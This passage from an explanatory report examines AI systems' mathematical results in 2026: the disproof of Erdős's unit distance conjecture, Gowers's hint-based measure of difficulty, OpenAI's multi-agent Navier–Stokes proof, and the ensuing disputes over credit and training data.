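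Tao later warned that good, fruitful open problems were being mined "in a non-renewable fashion" and could become scarce, in a passage that Willison quoted on 9 September 2026. Bloom's catalog gained 112 problems between October and August, but this does little to answer Tao's concern, because the additions came from Erdős and his collaborators, and Erdős died in 1996. AI can generate many new questions, but a good problem is one whose solution teaches mathematicians something, and it usually takes them years to discover which questions those are.

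Noga Alon of Princeton University, who has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, has already stopped trying to solve more. "Once AI started to solve them, there is no point anymore," he told Quanta. Tao fears that mathematicians may stop telling one another which directions look promising, because even a rumor that someone is working on a problem can now attract enough AI effort to solve it before the original researchers have developed their ideas.

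## Was the unit distance conjecture refuted by insight or by patience?

The unit distance problem had always attracted attention. Noga Alon believes that every mathematician working in combinatorial geometry had thought about it. He wrote this in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, a companion paper in which nine mathematicians verified, simplified and discussed OpenAI's counterexample. Erdős returned to the problem for decades, and by 1995 he was offering $500 for a proof or disproof. In April 2026, Bloom put it on a list of the top ten Erdős problems, partly to correct the impression that all Erdős problems were trivial. OpenAI announced its solution about a month later.

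The problem is to find the largest number of pairs among n points in the plane that can be exactly one unit apart. For five points, the maximum is seven. For large n nobody knows the exact number, so mathematicians study how fast it grows. Points in a row, one unit apart, give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n.

### Erdős's grid

In 1946, Erdős did better by shrinking the grid so that some diagonal pairs of points are also one unit apart. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths* explains this using 3² + 4² = 5². A point three steps across and four steps up is five steps away, so if each step is 1/5 of a unit, it is exactly one unit away. So are 11 other points, including the one five steps across. With steps of 1/√65, each point has 16 such neighbors, because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7².

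We can find numbers like 65 by treating the point a steps across and b steps up as the complex number a + bi, where i² = −1. If a and b are whole numbers, a + bi is a *Gaussian integer*. Some ordinary primes split into two mirror-image Gaussian integer factors, as in 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Taking one factor from each gives (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i or (2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i. Both lie √65 from zero, because replacing a factor with its mirror image doesn't change the length of the product. Each further prime of this kind doubles the number of neighbors.

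The disadvantage is that the grid has to be bigger. Including the primes 17 and then 29 gives 32 and then 64 neighbors, but it raises their distance from about 8 steps to 33 and then 179. If every doubling of the neighbors needed 17 times as many points, the number of neighbors would grow like n^0.24, because log 2/log 17 is about 0.24. But the primes keep getting larger, so each doubling costs more than the last. The number of pairs therefore grows only like

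n^(1 + c/log log n),

where c is a constant, and the exponent sinks toward 1 as n grows.

Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, so the exponent would always approach 1. The best proven upper bound, from 1984, grows like n^(4/3).

### Number systems of growing degree

Erdős used one number system and more and more primes, while the proof in OpenAI's *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances* keeps the primes fixed and uses larger and larger number systems.

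The *degree* of a number system is the number of ordinary fractions needed to specify one of its numbers. A number a + bi needs two, and if the system also contains √5 and √13, each number needs eight. In a suitable system of degree 2f, a well-chosen prime splits into f mirror-image pairs of factors, whereas 5 splits into only one pair among the Gaussian integers. Choosing one factor from each pair gives 2^f combinations from a single prime, about a thousand for f = 10 and a million for f = 20.

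Not every combination corresponds to an actual number in the system. But the combinations fall into a limited number of classes, so some class must contain many of them. Dividing one member of a class by another gives an actual number, and dividing that number by its mirror image gives a number of length 1. Among the Gaussian integers, for example, (2 + i)/(2 − i) = (3 + 4i)/5, which is one of the diagonals in Erdős's grid. The model's proof therefore has many steps of length 1 to use.

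It also needs a set of points for these steps to connect. A number in a larger system has several values. For instance, if a and b are integers, a + b√2 has a second value, a − b√2. Numbers of this form crowd together without limit on the number line. For example, 7 − 5√2 is about −0.07, but its second value, 7 + 5√2, is about 14. If we keep only the numbers whose values are all below some limit in size, a finite set remains, and it forms part of a regular grid in a space with one coordinate for each value.

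In the number systems that the model used, each number has f values, one in each of f complex planes, not counting mirror images. If one of these values has length 1, they all do. Adding such a number to a grid point moves it by exactly one unit in every plane. If the limit is large enough, enough of the moved points stay within it.

The last step keeps only each point's first value, which flattens the grid onto a single plane. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* calls the result a numerical "shadow." No two points merge, because different numbers have different first values. Each step of length 1 becomes a pair of points one unit apart.

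Suppose a system with f planes gives n points, where n is at most 1,000^f, and the points have at least 2^f neighbors on average. Since log 2/log 1,000 is about 0.1, the average number of neighbors is at least n^0.1, and the number of pairs grows at least as fast as n^1.1. The exponent no longer falls toward 1 as n grows, and any exponent that stays a fixed amount above 1 refutes the conjecture.

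In most families of number systems, the number of classes and the spacing of the grid grow so fast with the degree that they cancel the gain. Golod–Shafarevich theory provides exceptions in the form of infinite towers, where each system contains the one before and both quantities grow slowly enough to preserve the gain. A group of symmetries describes each tower. A finite group of this kind with d generators must have more than d²/4 relations between them. The group in the companion paper's example has five generators and at most six relations, which is fewer than 5²/4 = 6.25, so the group and its tower are infinite.

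Number theorists knew these towers well and had used them to build error-correcting codes and sphere packings. But those problems already involve many dimensions, while the unit distance problem is about the plane. In this report's terms, the model produced a new result by combining known methods but did not invent a new concept.

### A very small gain

The model proved that some fixed gain exists but didn't calculate it. The simplified proof in the companion paper gives an exponent of about 1 + 6.24 × 10⁻³⁸. The gain is so small because the mathematicians chose simple values that were only just sufficient. For each unit of f, their proof guarantees that the number of neighbors grows by a factor less than a billionth of a billionth above 1, while the number of points may grow by a factor with about six billion billion digits.

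OpenAI (2026) reported that Will Sawin of Princeton University raised the exponent to 1.014 by choosing the values more carefully. A blog post, *Improving the lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026), claims an exponent of 1.0317, obtained with the help of GPT-5.5 Pro. The conjecture is false, but the original question is still open because even this exponent is far below the upper limit of 4/3.

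The new arrangements also need an enormous number of points before they produce more unit distances than Erdős's. By a rough estimate that takes c = log 2 and ignores smaller terms, Sawin's exponent overtakes Erdős's only when n has about 10²¹ digits. Understanding AI built a small arrangement of a similar kind with 1,345 points and 5,916 unit distances, while a square grid with slightly fewer points has 7,632. Nobody could have found the counterexample by drawing points or running a computer search over small cases.

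### Why people had missed it

Bloom was very surprised by the result, but less so when he learned that it was a counterexample, and less again when he saw that it extended Erdős's own grid. He thinks people missed it because a good mathematician would have had to meet four conditions at once:

1. spend significant time on the unit distance problem;
2. seriously try to disprove the conjecture, although Erdős repeatedly said he believed it;
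3. think it worthwhile to extend the grid to other number systems;
4. know enough class field theory, the branch of number theory behind the towers, to recognize that suitable ones exist.

If one in ten of the relevant mathematicians met each condition, independently of the others, only one in 10,000 would meet all four. The real odds may be worse, because people who meet the last condition tend not to meet the first. The number theorists Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard University and Arul Shankar of the University of Toronto, who co-wrote the companion paper, had never heard of the problem before they saw the solution.

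Wood believes that if someone had assembled the paper's authors a month earlier to look for a counterexample, they would have found one in about as much time as they spent studying the model's. But nobody had a particular reason to assemble them. Her claim is plausible, although nobody can test it now that the answer is known. It also assumes that most of Bloom's conditions were already met, since the group would have had the right expertise, been working on this problem and been told to disprove the conjecture.

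Jacob Tsimerman, also at Toronto, came closer to providing a real test. At another mathematician's suggestion, he had briefly looked for a counterexample using many different number systems whose degree stayed below a fixed limit. This could not have worked because, as *A digestion of unit distance constructions* explains, systems of bounded degree only recover Erdős's bound. Tsimerman also thought of letting the degree grow, but he considered it a "very scary dynamic" that takes a lot of time and frequently fails. Someone who tries it has to decide how large the primes and the region should be and how much splitting to demand, and most choices fail. He thinks AI systems may have an edge because they can explore such options for longer without being overwhelmed.

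Tsimerman's account is the best evidence for patience, because he had thought of the key idea and didn't pursue it. But Sawin's explanation of why the idea is hard to trust supports insight. Replacing the Gaussian integers with any other fixed number system gives the same bound as Erdős's, so someone who tested a few systems would see no sign that the choice mattered. The bound improves only if we instead fix the size of the region and let the degree of the number system grow. Shankar says that number theorists often fix a prime and vary the number system, but much less often use a tower of growing degree this way. He considers the proof an example of a model having an original and ingenious idea.

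Alon emphasizes that many excellent researchers had tried and failed to solve the problem, so it was not simply neglected. But Bloom points out that most of them were probably trying to prove the conjecture. Nobody can prove a false statement, so their failures are weak evidence about how hard it was to find a counterexample.

### Gowers's measure of difficulty

W. T. Gowers, a Fields medalist at the Collège de France, at first thought the model had proved the conjecture. He spent an evening wondering whether it might soon be all over for mathematicians, and was relieved to learn the next morning that it was a disproof. A proof would probably have required a major new idea. He could more easily imagine a model finding a counterexample by trying many things until it got lucky, although he did not claim that this had happened.

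To make the distinction more precise, Gowers proposes measuring a proof's difficulty by the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. If a hint is k bits long and the expert then needs time t to complete the proof, the difficulty is roughly

2^k + t.

The first term is there because an expert without the hint could try all 2^k possible hints of that length. The difficulty of the proof is the lowest total over all possible hints.

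For example, suppose we measure t in hours, and an expert needs an hour to see whether a hint is leading anywhere. Here are two invented problems:

| Length of hint | Problem A: time after hint | Problem A: total | Problem B: time after hint | Problem B: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 bits | 100,000 | 100,001 | 1,000,000,000 | 1,000,000,001 |
| 10 bits | 50 | **1,074** | 100,000,000 | 100,001,024 |
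| 20 bits | 20 | 1,048,596 | 10,000 | **1,058,576** |
| 30 bits | 10 | 1,073,741,834 | 50 | 1,073,741,874 |

Problem A needs one surprising idea that takes ten bits to describe, after which the proof is a week or so of work. Its difficulty is about 1,000 hours, most of which is spent searching for the idea. Problem B needs several ideas, and an enormous amount of work remains after the first ten bits of hint. Its difficulty is about a million hours, or 500 years for someone who works 2,000 hours a year.

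Patience can solve problem A, but it is a slow way to solve problems like B, because a thousand times as much searching makes up for only about ten more bits of missing hint. Stronger reasoning is more efficient. If a model's judgment of what looks promising supplied ten of problem B's 20 bits, the total would fall to 2^10 + 10,000, or about 11,000 hours.

For the unit distance problem, Gowers's first hint would be to look for a counterexample. This hint is nominally one bit, since the only options are proof and disproof. But if experts gave the conjecture only a 5% chance of being false, the hint would be worth log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, because it would surprise them more. He thinks a second hint, also generic, would get an expert well into the proof, since it is natural to generalize the Gaussian integers to other number systems. Sawin suggested a third hint, to use systems of increasing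 degree while keeping the primes bounded. Even with all three hints, completing the proof would probably not have been routine.

Gowers's impression is that the full list of hints would still be fairly short. He guesses that a list for the related distinct distances problem would be quite a bit longer, because Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof relied on several surprising ideas. This would make the unit distance problem more like A than B. Gowers admits that he is "speculating wildly," and nobody has worked out the lengths. The formula is also rough. For example, if an expert had to spend the full time t on every possible hint, the total time would be closer to 2^k × t.

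Despite the comparison, Gowers would have recommended the paper without hesitation to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals. He also expects that AI will soon solve many problems that are harder to dismiss as having been easier than they looked.

### What the model tried

According to Scientific American, the model produced hundreds of pages of reasoning. OpenAI's *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Solution to the Unit Distance Problem* is an edited summary, so it is a better guide to which ideas the model tried than to how much work it put into each.

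The model first checked whether the wording of the question left a loophole. It then combined steps of length 1 in many unrelated directions, which gives only about n log n pairs of points at distance 1, fewer than Erdős's grid gives. It tried the corners of regular polygons, the powers of (3 + 4i)/5, and arrangements borrowed from finite number systems. It also looked for a proof of the conjecture using graph theory and the theory of rigid frameworks. In each case, it did a short calculation or identified an obstacle, then moved on.

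Early on, the model considered letting the degree grow, but saw that the number of points would grow too. Several pages later, it wrote that the enormous degree of some constructions might be "a source of possible counterexamples" and went back to number systems. Like Tsimerman, it had found a good reason to give up on the idea, but it returned to it. Shankar, who studied the model's reasoning, observed that most of it went into looking for a counterexample. The model moved quickly through many ideas, then worked methodically on the crucial one. It needed patience to get that far and judgment to recognize which idea deserved more work.

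vzocca, in *A Discovery by Accident?*, takes a more skeptical view. On this account, the model recombines pieces of its training data without any sense of whether the result is true, and a discovery is a hallucination that happens to be correct. People then supply all the judgment. vzocca also objects that nobody outside OpenAI knows how many failed attempts surrounded the success.

The first part of this argument is too strong. The model rejected many of its own ideas for sound mathematical reasons, which is hard to explain if it had no sense of what is true. OpenAI also reports that an automated grader had rated the proof correct with high confidence before any person examined it. But we don't know how often that grader approves wrong proofs, so its rating doesn't show that people were unnecessary.

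The second objection has a partial answer. After checking the proof, OpenAI measured how often its models solved the problem with different amounts of computation. According to Understanding AI, OpenAI's chart shows that the internal model succeeded about half the time with the largest budget. The original success was therefore not a one-in-a-million accident, although the model still needed a long attempt.

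A weaker model may have needed help as well as time. Understanding AI reports that Xiao Ma, a mathematician at the University of Michigan, got GPT-5.5 to disprove the conjecture with a small hint. This fits Gowers's view that a stronger reasoner needs a shorter hint, but how well it fits depends on what the hint was. A suggestion to look for a counterexample would leave most of the work to GPT-5.5, while a suggestion to use systems of growing degree would reveal the main idea. Ma also had the advantage of choosing the hint after the solution was public.

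### The Stellar Colosseum rerun

Google researchers tried the problem again with a different model and a great deal of organized effort. *Stellar Colosseum* (Lin, Woodruff and colleagues, 2026) describes their harness, which prompts a model for many strategies. Other copies of the model look for faults in each one, and further copies combine the proposals with the criticisms. When a strategy seems well enough developed, the harness divides the proof into sections, works on them in parallel and checks the assembled draft. It records useful results and failed approaches for later rounds.

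After OpenAI's announcement, the team ran this harness on the unit distance problem, using Gemini 3.1 Pro without internet access. The model's training data probably did not include the solution, because Google had already used the model in AlphaProof Nexus, whose results it announced two days after OpenAI's. The run went through 15 rounds of exploration. Some of the harness's searches on open problems start each round with slightly more than 100 proposals. If this run did the same, it would have considered over 1,500 proposals before combining them.

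The result was a 22-page draft that Lin and colleagues call an independent rediscovery of the central architecture of OpenAI's solution, because it also relies on infinite towers of number systems. But they say only that the draft was "pursuing" a fixed gain in the exponent, and they report no expert review or formal check of it. The draft is therefore evidence that the harness found the right general approach, but not yet that it found a complete proof. The details also seem to differ, since the draft uses relative units, a source of numbers of length 1 that OpenAI's model had rejected for the type of system it eventually used.

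We also can't rule out that the harness was given a hint. Lin and colleagues publish shortened versions of its prompts, which are generic and don't mention number systems. In one, they even tell the model to keep trying to prove a statement unless it has a solid reason to think the statement false. But they don't publish the wording of the problem. The draft's title includes the phrase "a constructive lower bound," and if the researchers asked the model for such a bound, they gave it Gowers's first hint, which is to look for better arrangements of points. They also knew that the problem had a solution, so they had a reason to keep going that nobody had before May.

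If the draft is correct, it will strengthen the case for patience. Lin and colleagues don't report what Gemini 3.1 Pro did on this problem without the harness, but they make that comparison on TCS-Bench, a set of 300 theorems from computer science research papers. The harness raised the model's score from 30.3% to 54.0%, according to an automated grader. The stronger GPT-5.6 Pro scored 68.0% without it. So on those problems, organized effort made up for much, but not all, of the gap in reasoning strength.

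### How autonomous was the original run?

OpenAI describes its run as completely automated. It says the model was general-purpose, with no special training in mathematics and no harness for searching through proof strategies. An AI wrote the prompt, and another AI system graded the answer. The companion paper says the model generated the mathematics "in one shot," and that people then improved the presentation with the help of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Bloom confirms that the original proof was completely valid, although people later improved it considerably.

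OpenAI has published the prompt and the model's original answer, so outsiders can check some of this. The answer is highly compressed but contains the whole argument. The prompt doesn't mention number systems or indicate whether the conjecture was true, but it may have helped a little. It treated a proof and a disproof as equally acceptable, while most specialists had seriously considered only a proof. It also ruled out partial progress, such as improving the 1984 upper bound, which was a natural goal for anyone who believed the conjecture.

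The nine mathematicians could verify that the proof was correct, but none of them says they watched the run, so outsiders have only OpenAI's account of how the model found it. OpenAI also chose the problem, and the record it published of the model's reasoning was rewritten.

Wood notes that the model's paper did not properly cite closely related ideas in the literature. Mathematicians would assume that a human author who didn't cite these ideas had come up with them independently, but a model may have learned them in training. Victor Wang, another of the nine, thinks the model's reasoning probably drew on papers by Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna about towers of this kind. If he is right, the result is still new, but the model didn't have to work out the most technical part alone.

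OpenAI says that it tested the model on "a collection of Erdős problems," without saying how many. The repeated runs show that the model could solve this problem fairly reliably, but not how many equally famous problems it failed to solve.

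## What did ten thousand agents contribute to the Navier–Stokes result?

According to OpenAI, one model working from one prompt disproved the unit distance conjecture. Less than four months later, the company announced that about 10,000 agents working together had solved the much more famous Navier–Stokes problem. It is hard to tell how much the number of agents mattered, because the second run also involved a newer model and repeated human intervention, and mathematicians had already found a promising approach.

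### A singularity under a smooth force

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids. Engineers and scientists use them to design aircraft, forecast the weather and study blood flow. In standard notation, they are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f, with ∇·u = 0.

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity (internal friction) and f is any outside force, such as gravity. The left side is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid, and ∇·u = 0 means the fluid doesn't compress.

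The open question was whether motion that starts out smooth always stays smooth, or whether the speed can grow without limit within a finite time. Mathematicians call such a breakdown a singularity, or a blowup. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. Charles Fefferman of Princeton University wrote the official description, which accepts a proof of any one of four statements:

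| Statement | Space | Outside force | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Infinite | None | Smooth motion always stays smooth |
| B | Repeating in every direction | None | Smooth motion always stays smooth |
| C | Infinite | Smooth | Some smooth motion breaks down |
| D | Repeating in every direction | Smooth | Some smooth motion breaks down |

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced a proof of C and D on 8 September 2026. In the proof, the fluid starts at rest, and a smooth force sets it moving. A vortex forms, spirals inward and stretches into a thin thread, spinning ever faster. The energy stays finite because the fast region shrinks. For example, if the speed doubled each time the region's volume fell to an eighth, the energy in the region would halve, since energy is proportional to volume times speed squared.

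OpenAI did not claim to have settled the problem without a force. Statements A and C could both be true, because a fluid left alone might always stay smooth even if a suitable force could make it break down. Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* reports that most experts leave the force, f, out because they assume it doesn't affect whether the equations blow up. It adds that nobody knows whether the proof can work without f, so some mathematicians may consider the use of f a loophole. However, *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the official description has always allowed a force.

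The force has to be smooth, because otherwise the problem would be easy. Anyone could choose a motion that speeds up without limit, put it into the equations and solve for the force, f. Usually f would also grow without limit, so the solution would show only that an infinite force can produce an infinite speed.

Two simpler equations for a single speed u(t) show how to avoid this. Let u = 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1. If the equation is du/dt = −u + f, the force f must be 1/(1 − t)² + 1/(1 − t), which reaches 10,100 at t = 0.99. If the equation is du/dt = u² + f, no force is needed, because du/dt and u² both equal 1/(1 − t)² and cancel. OpenAI's proof depends on a similar cancellation between acceleration, pressure, momentum transfer and viscosity. Each of these terms can become enormous, but the force only has to supply the difference, which stays smooth.

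### The approach that people had developed

"Ten years ago, nobody believed there was a singularity for Navier-Stokes," the Spanish mathematician Diego Córdoba says in Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. Since 2013, the dominant approach had been to find a likely singularity by computer simulation and then prove it was real by accounting for every possible error. Córdoba's doctoral student Luis Martínez-Zoroa developed methods that needed no computer. He and Córdoba build an infinite series of layers, each of which solves the equations without a singularity, and combine them into a solution that has one.

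Each layer requires only a smooth force, but the combined force may not be smooth. Suppose layer n adds a force of 2^(−n) × sin(4ⁿx). The heights of these waves (1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on) add up to 1, but their steepest slopes are 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the total is too jagged to have a slope anywhere. If the heights were 2^(−n²) instead, the waves would shrink fast enough for the total to be smooth.

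By 2023, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had used their method to show that the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity, can blow up under a rough force. The remaining step was to find layers whose combined force is smooth.

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working in his spare time, took up the method about a year before OpenAI's announcement. They used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex. On 15 August 2026, they found a blowup of the Euler equations under a smooth force, and within a week they had checked the proof in Lean. They also say they have a proof for a somewhat easier version of Navier–Stokes, but had not verified it when OpenAI made its announcement.

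### The run

OpenAI had been training a new internal model since 28 August and considered it significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September, OpenAI's researchers heard a rumor that two Millennium problems had been solved. They set the model to work on all six open Millennium problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, and on a few other important problems. "We didn't expect it to solve any," the researcher Noam Brown said, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026).

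The agents worked in groups. They could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and exchange messages within their group. For Navier–Stokes, the researchers gave some groups statements A and B and others C and D, so the system looked for both a proof and a disproof.

The researchers also set some easier problems, including whether solutions to the Euler equations can blow up without any force. Nearly 100 agents showed in about 50 hours that they can. This goes further than Buckmaster and Alpöge's result in one respect, since a force of zero is also a smooth force.

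The researchers then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems, and gave them the Euler proof. They switched the agents to a later version of the model when it became available. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, then used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on in new prompts.

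One of the groups that received these prompts, with about 10,000 agents working at once, found the proof on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean and verifying it.

OpenAI reports that the agents sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens in solving Navier–Stokes. That would average about 270 messages and 13 million tokens for each of 10,000 agents. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) estimated that the 300 billion tokens used on all the problems would cost $15 million at Astra's public prices. At the same rate, Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million, more than 20,000 times the budget for one attempt at a conjecture in FrontierMath Erdős.

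If 10,000 agents had worked for all 88 hours, they would have put in 880,000 hours, or 440 years for a mathematician who works 2,000 hours a year. The real total is lower because the number of agents grew during the run.

### Four possible causes

The Euler result is the best evidence that the model itself was strong. A hundred agents working for 50 hours is 5,000 hours of work, or two and a half working years, which is not much for a problem this important. But OpenAI doesn't say how Astra would have done with the same agents and prompts.

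The evidence that scale helped is weaker. OpenAI used about a hundred times as many agents on Navier–Stokes as on Euler, but it also gave them the Euler proof, a later version of the model and ideas from other groups. Any of these could explain the result. The other 170 billion tokens went to Euler and the remaining problems, and OpenAI announced no solution to any of the other five Millennium problems. That suggests effort alone was not enough, though moving agents to Navier–Stokes also reduced the chance of solving the others.

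Human direction clearly mattered. Scientific American first reported, based on Buckmaster's account, that OpenAI had finished the job with a single prompt. But OpenAI's own description says that people chose the problems, decided which statements each group should work on, and concentrated the effort on Navier–Stokes after the Euler result. However, OpenAI also says that the ideas it passed between groups came from the agents, so its staff may have contributed more as managers than as mathematicians.

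The agents also had a good strategy to follow. The European Mathematical Society (2026) wrote that the solution uses a strategy closely related to one suggested by Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng, and that the paper acknowledges mathematicians and AI models working together. Martin Hairer, a Fields medalist at EPFL, said that everyone had expected Navier–Stokes to be the next Millennium problem to be solved. The agents may have succeeded on Navier–Stokes, and not on the Riemann hypothesis, partly because people had already brought Navier–Stokes closer to a solution.

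Buckmaster and Alpöge's work is a rough comparison. They reached a blowup of the Euler equations under a smooth force, using publicly available models and no large group of agents. Up to that point, expert direction and a good approach evidently replaced a lot of computation. But they needed most of a year and had not solved the full Navier–Stokes problem.

Separating the causes would require further runs, none of which OpenAI's account includes:

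| Comparison run | What it would help to measure |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra with the same agents, prompts and number of tokens | The new model's reasoning strength |
| The new model with 100 agents | The effect of scale |
| 10,000 agents that cannot exchange messages | The benefit of working together |
| The same agents without the Euler proof or ideas from other groups | The effect of passing on results |
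| A model that has never seen the papers on the layered method | The value of the existing approach |
| Several repeats of the original run | The role of luck |

The run without the papers would be especially difficult. Blocking them in the agents' copy of the internet would not be enough, because the model may have learned the method in training. Repeating the Navier–Stokes effort ten times would also be expensive, costing about $65 million at Astra's prices. For the unit distance problem, by contrast, OpenAI did measure how often its model succeeded with different amounts of computation.

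Even without these runs, we can tell that the agents did more than repeat a known argument, because no published work had produced a Navier–Stokes singularity under a smooth force. The 10,000-agent run is strong evidence that a large, directed group of agents can finish a difficult research program that people have started. It is much weaker evidence that the agents could have found the program themselves, or that the task needed so many of them.

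### The dispute over credit and data

Buckmaster published his and Alpöge's results late on 7 September, hours before OpenAI's announcement, along with a statement about how OpenAI had treated them. He said OpenAI had started its effort only after information about their work reached the company. OpenAI agrees that a rumor prompted the effort, and says it later realized the rumor was about Buckmaster and Alpöge. It recognizes their priority on the forced Euler problem but claims the Navier–Stokes result for itself.

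OpenAI and the pair also disagree about what the company offered. OpenAI says it proposed publishing at the same time and recognizing the pair's priority in a joint announcement. Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem* reports a different account from Buckmaster, who says the company offered to let him write the paper on the full result if he credited its model, but would not accept Alpöge, who works for a competitor, as a co-author.

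Part of the disagreement is about how similar the proofs are. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the approaches "appear to be different." Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* covers a press briefing by Sébastien Bubeck, who led the effort. He said that OpenAI's model solved Euler by a totally different method from Buckmaster and Alpöge's, but that its Navier–Stokes solution followed a method similar to theirs.

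The similarity doesn't prove that OpenAI or its agents had seen the pair's unpublished work. Statements C and D both mention a force, and Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had already published their method. OpenAI would also have had little reason to spread its agents over all six problems if it had known which problem and method the rumor concerned. But only OpenAI can confirm how it ran the search, and Buckmaster remains suspicious. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), he says there is "so much circumstantial evidence" that "they" knew more than they admitted, and adds that "they" could mean the agents.

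He and Alpöge had been putting their drafts into Codex. On 8 September, OpenAI's page said that nobody had accessed specific user data to solve the problem, but that the company "cannot rule out that de-identified data derived from their usage of our products" had helped to improve its models, though it considered this unlikely. The wording was still there on 9 September. On 13 September, Popular AI attributed it to OpenAI's "initial account," which suggests that the company had changed the page by then.

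These statements are compatible. An agent that opened the pair's Codex sessions would have accessed specific user data, but a model trained on the text of those sessions with the names removed would not have needed to open them. The Indian Express' *Navier-Stokes problem* explains that removing a person's identity from a text doesn't necessarily remove the ideas in it. By default, OpenAI doesn't train on business customers' data, but it may train on conversations from personal accounts unless the user opts out.

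Nobody has shown that the drafts were in the training data, and Buckmaster said in his statement that he didn't know whether they were. The dates don't rule it out, since OpenAI began training the model 13 days after Buckmaster and Alpöge's breakthrough on Euler. If the drafts were included, the model may have recalled part of the method for making the force smooth. That wouldn't explain the whole result, because Buckmaster and Alpöge had no proof for the full Navier–Stokes equations.

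Many mathematicians objected to OpenAI's behavior regardless of the truth about the data. They consider it bad form to hear about a colleague's promising early results and then rush to finish the work first, because if everyone did this, people would have to keep their ideas secret. On 11 September, 25 Fields Medal winners published a statement criticizing "misaligned goals" between AI companies and mathematicians. OpenAI responded on 21 September by announcing an independent advisory group, which includes Hairer, to help review and share new results, but the group has no say in how fast OpenAI pursues them.

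Willison compared the episode to computer security, where a rumor that a program has a flaw may now be enough for someone to send agents to find it. A rumor is a short hint, in the terms Gowers used for the unit distance proof. People learn from it that a problem may be within reach, and a company with enough computing power can search for the rest of the solution.

### A correct proof that taught people little

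The written proof is 166 pages long, and mathematicians who tried to read it learned very little at first. "The paper is not written for humans," Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told NPR in September. He complained that it doesn't separate the important parts from the routine ones or explain how the ideas fit together. James Maynard, a Fields medalist at the University of Oxford, said it had been very difficult for people to get any understanding from the proof.

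Lean checks whether each step follows but doesn't show which steps matter, so it can't help with this. Someone can know that every line of a proof is correct and still be unable to apply its method to another problem. For Navier–Stokes, the method may be more valuable than the answer. Real fluids consist of molecules, so the singularity has no immediate practical use, but Buckmaster expects that a deeper understanding of the equations would provide new tools for studying turbulence and lift.

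In KSL's *OpenAI says it has solved one of math's*, Terence Tao compared the result to watching the first ten minutes of a film and then skipping to the last ten, which resolves the plot but loses most of the value of the experience. Fefferman said he was thrilled to see the problem solved, though he called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

The understanding may come later. Gómez-Serrano thinks the paper could advance the field after serious rewriting, and mathematicians have already written clearer versions of the unit distance proof and the solution to Erdős problem 1196. Buckmaster and Alpöge's papers need similar work. Buckmaster apologized for publishing them in a hurry and called one "AI slop." Experts can't say whether OpenAI's proof contains a new concept or a very skillful use of the layered method until they have understood it in detail.

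### Where the proof stands

The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that OpenAI published the Lean code, so anyone can check it. The code compiled as expected, but people still have to confirm that the statement in Lean matches the official problem. By 22 September, Gómez-Serrano described a consensus among mathematicians that the proof was correct.

As of December 2026, the proof is not an officially recognized solution. TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem* explains that the Clay Institute requires publication in an approved outlet, at least two years of scrutiny and broad acceptance by mathematicians. The institute therefore can't award the prize for this proof before September 2028, and OpenAI says it does not intend to claim the prize.

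NPR's report of 28 November, Brumfiel's *Did AI just solve a century-old math problem?* (2026), is almost certainly about a problem other than Navier–Stokes. Two days earlier, Brumfiel's *The math community reacts to an AI-generated solution* (2026) described an old "hypothesis" that AI had verified. This fits the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge said on 20 November that he had proved it with Claude, according to Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*. He also released 17 million lines of Lean code, but other mathematicians had yet to check the proof. Nautilus' *From Solving to “Digesting”* puts the proof at roughly 250,000 pages, about 1,500 times as long as OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper.

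## Does sustained attention work where answers are hard to check?

Lean could verify OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof before anyone understood it. Most fields have nothing like Lean, so when a model produces thousands of candidate answers, people have to find the good ones. How much work that takes depends on how they can check an answer:

| Method of checking | Rough time per answer | Common way to go wrong |
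|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Seconds to hours | The formal statement doesn't match the question |
| Automatic score | Seconds to hours | The score rewards something other than the goal |
| Laboratory experiment | Days to years | The measurement is noisy or covers only part of the claim |
| Expert judgment | Days to years | Experts disagree or overlook errors |

One project can involve several of these. A biologist can confirm in minutes that a stretch of DNA repeats, but may need years to find out what it does.

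### A thousand proposals

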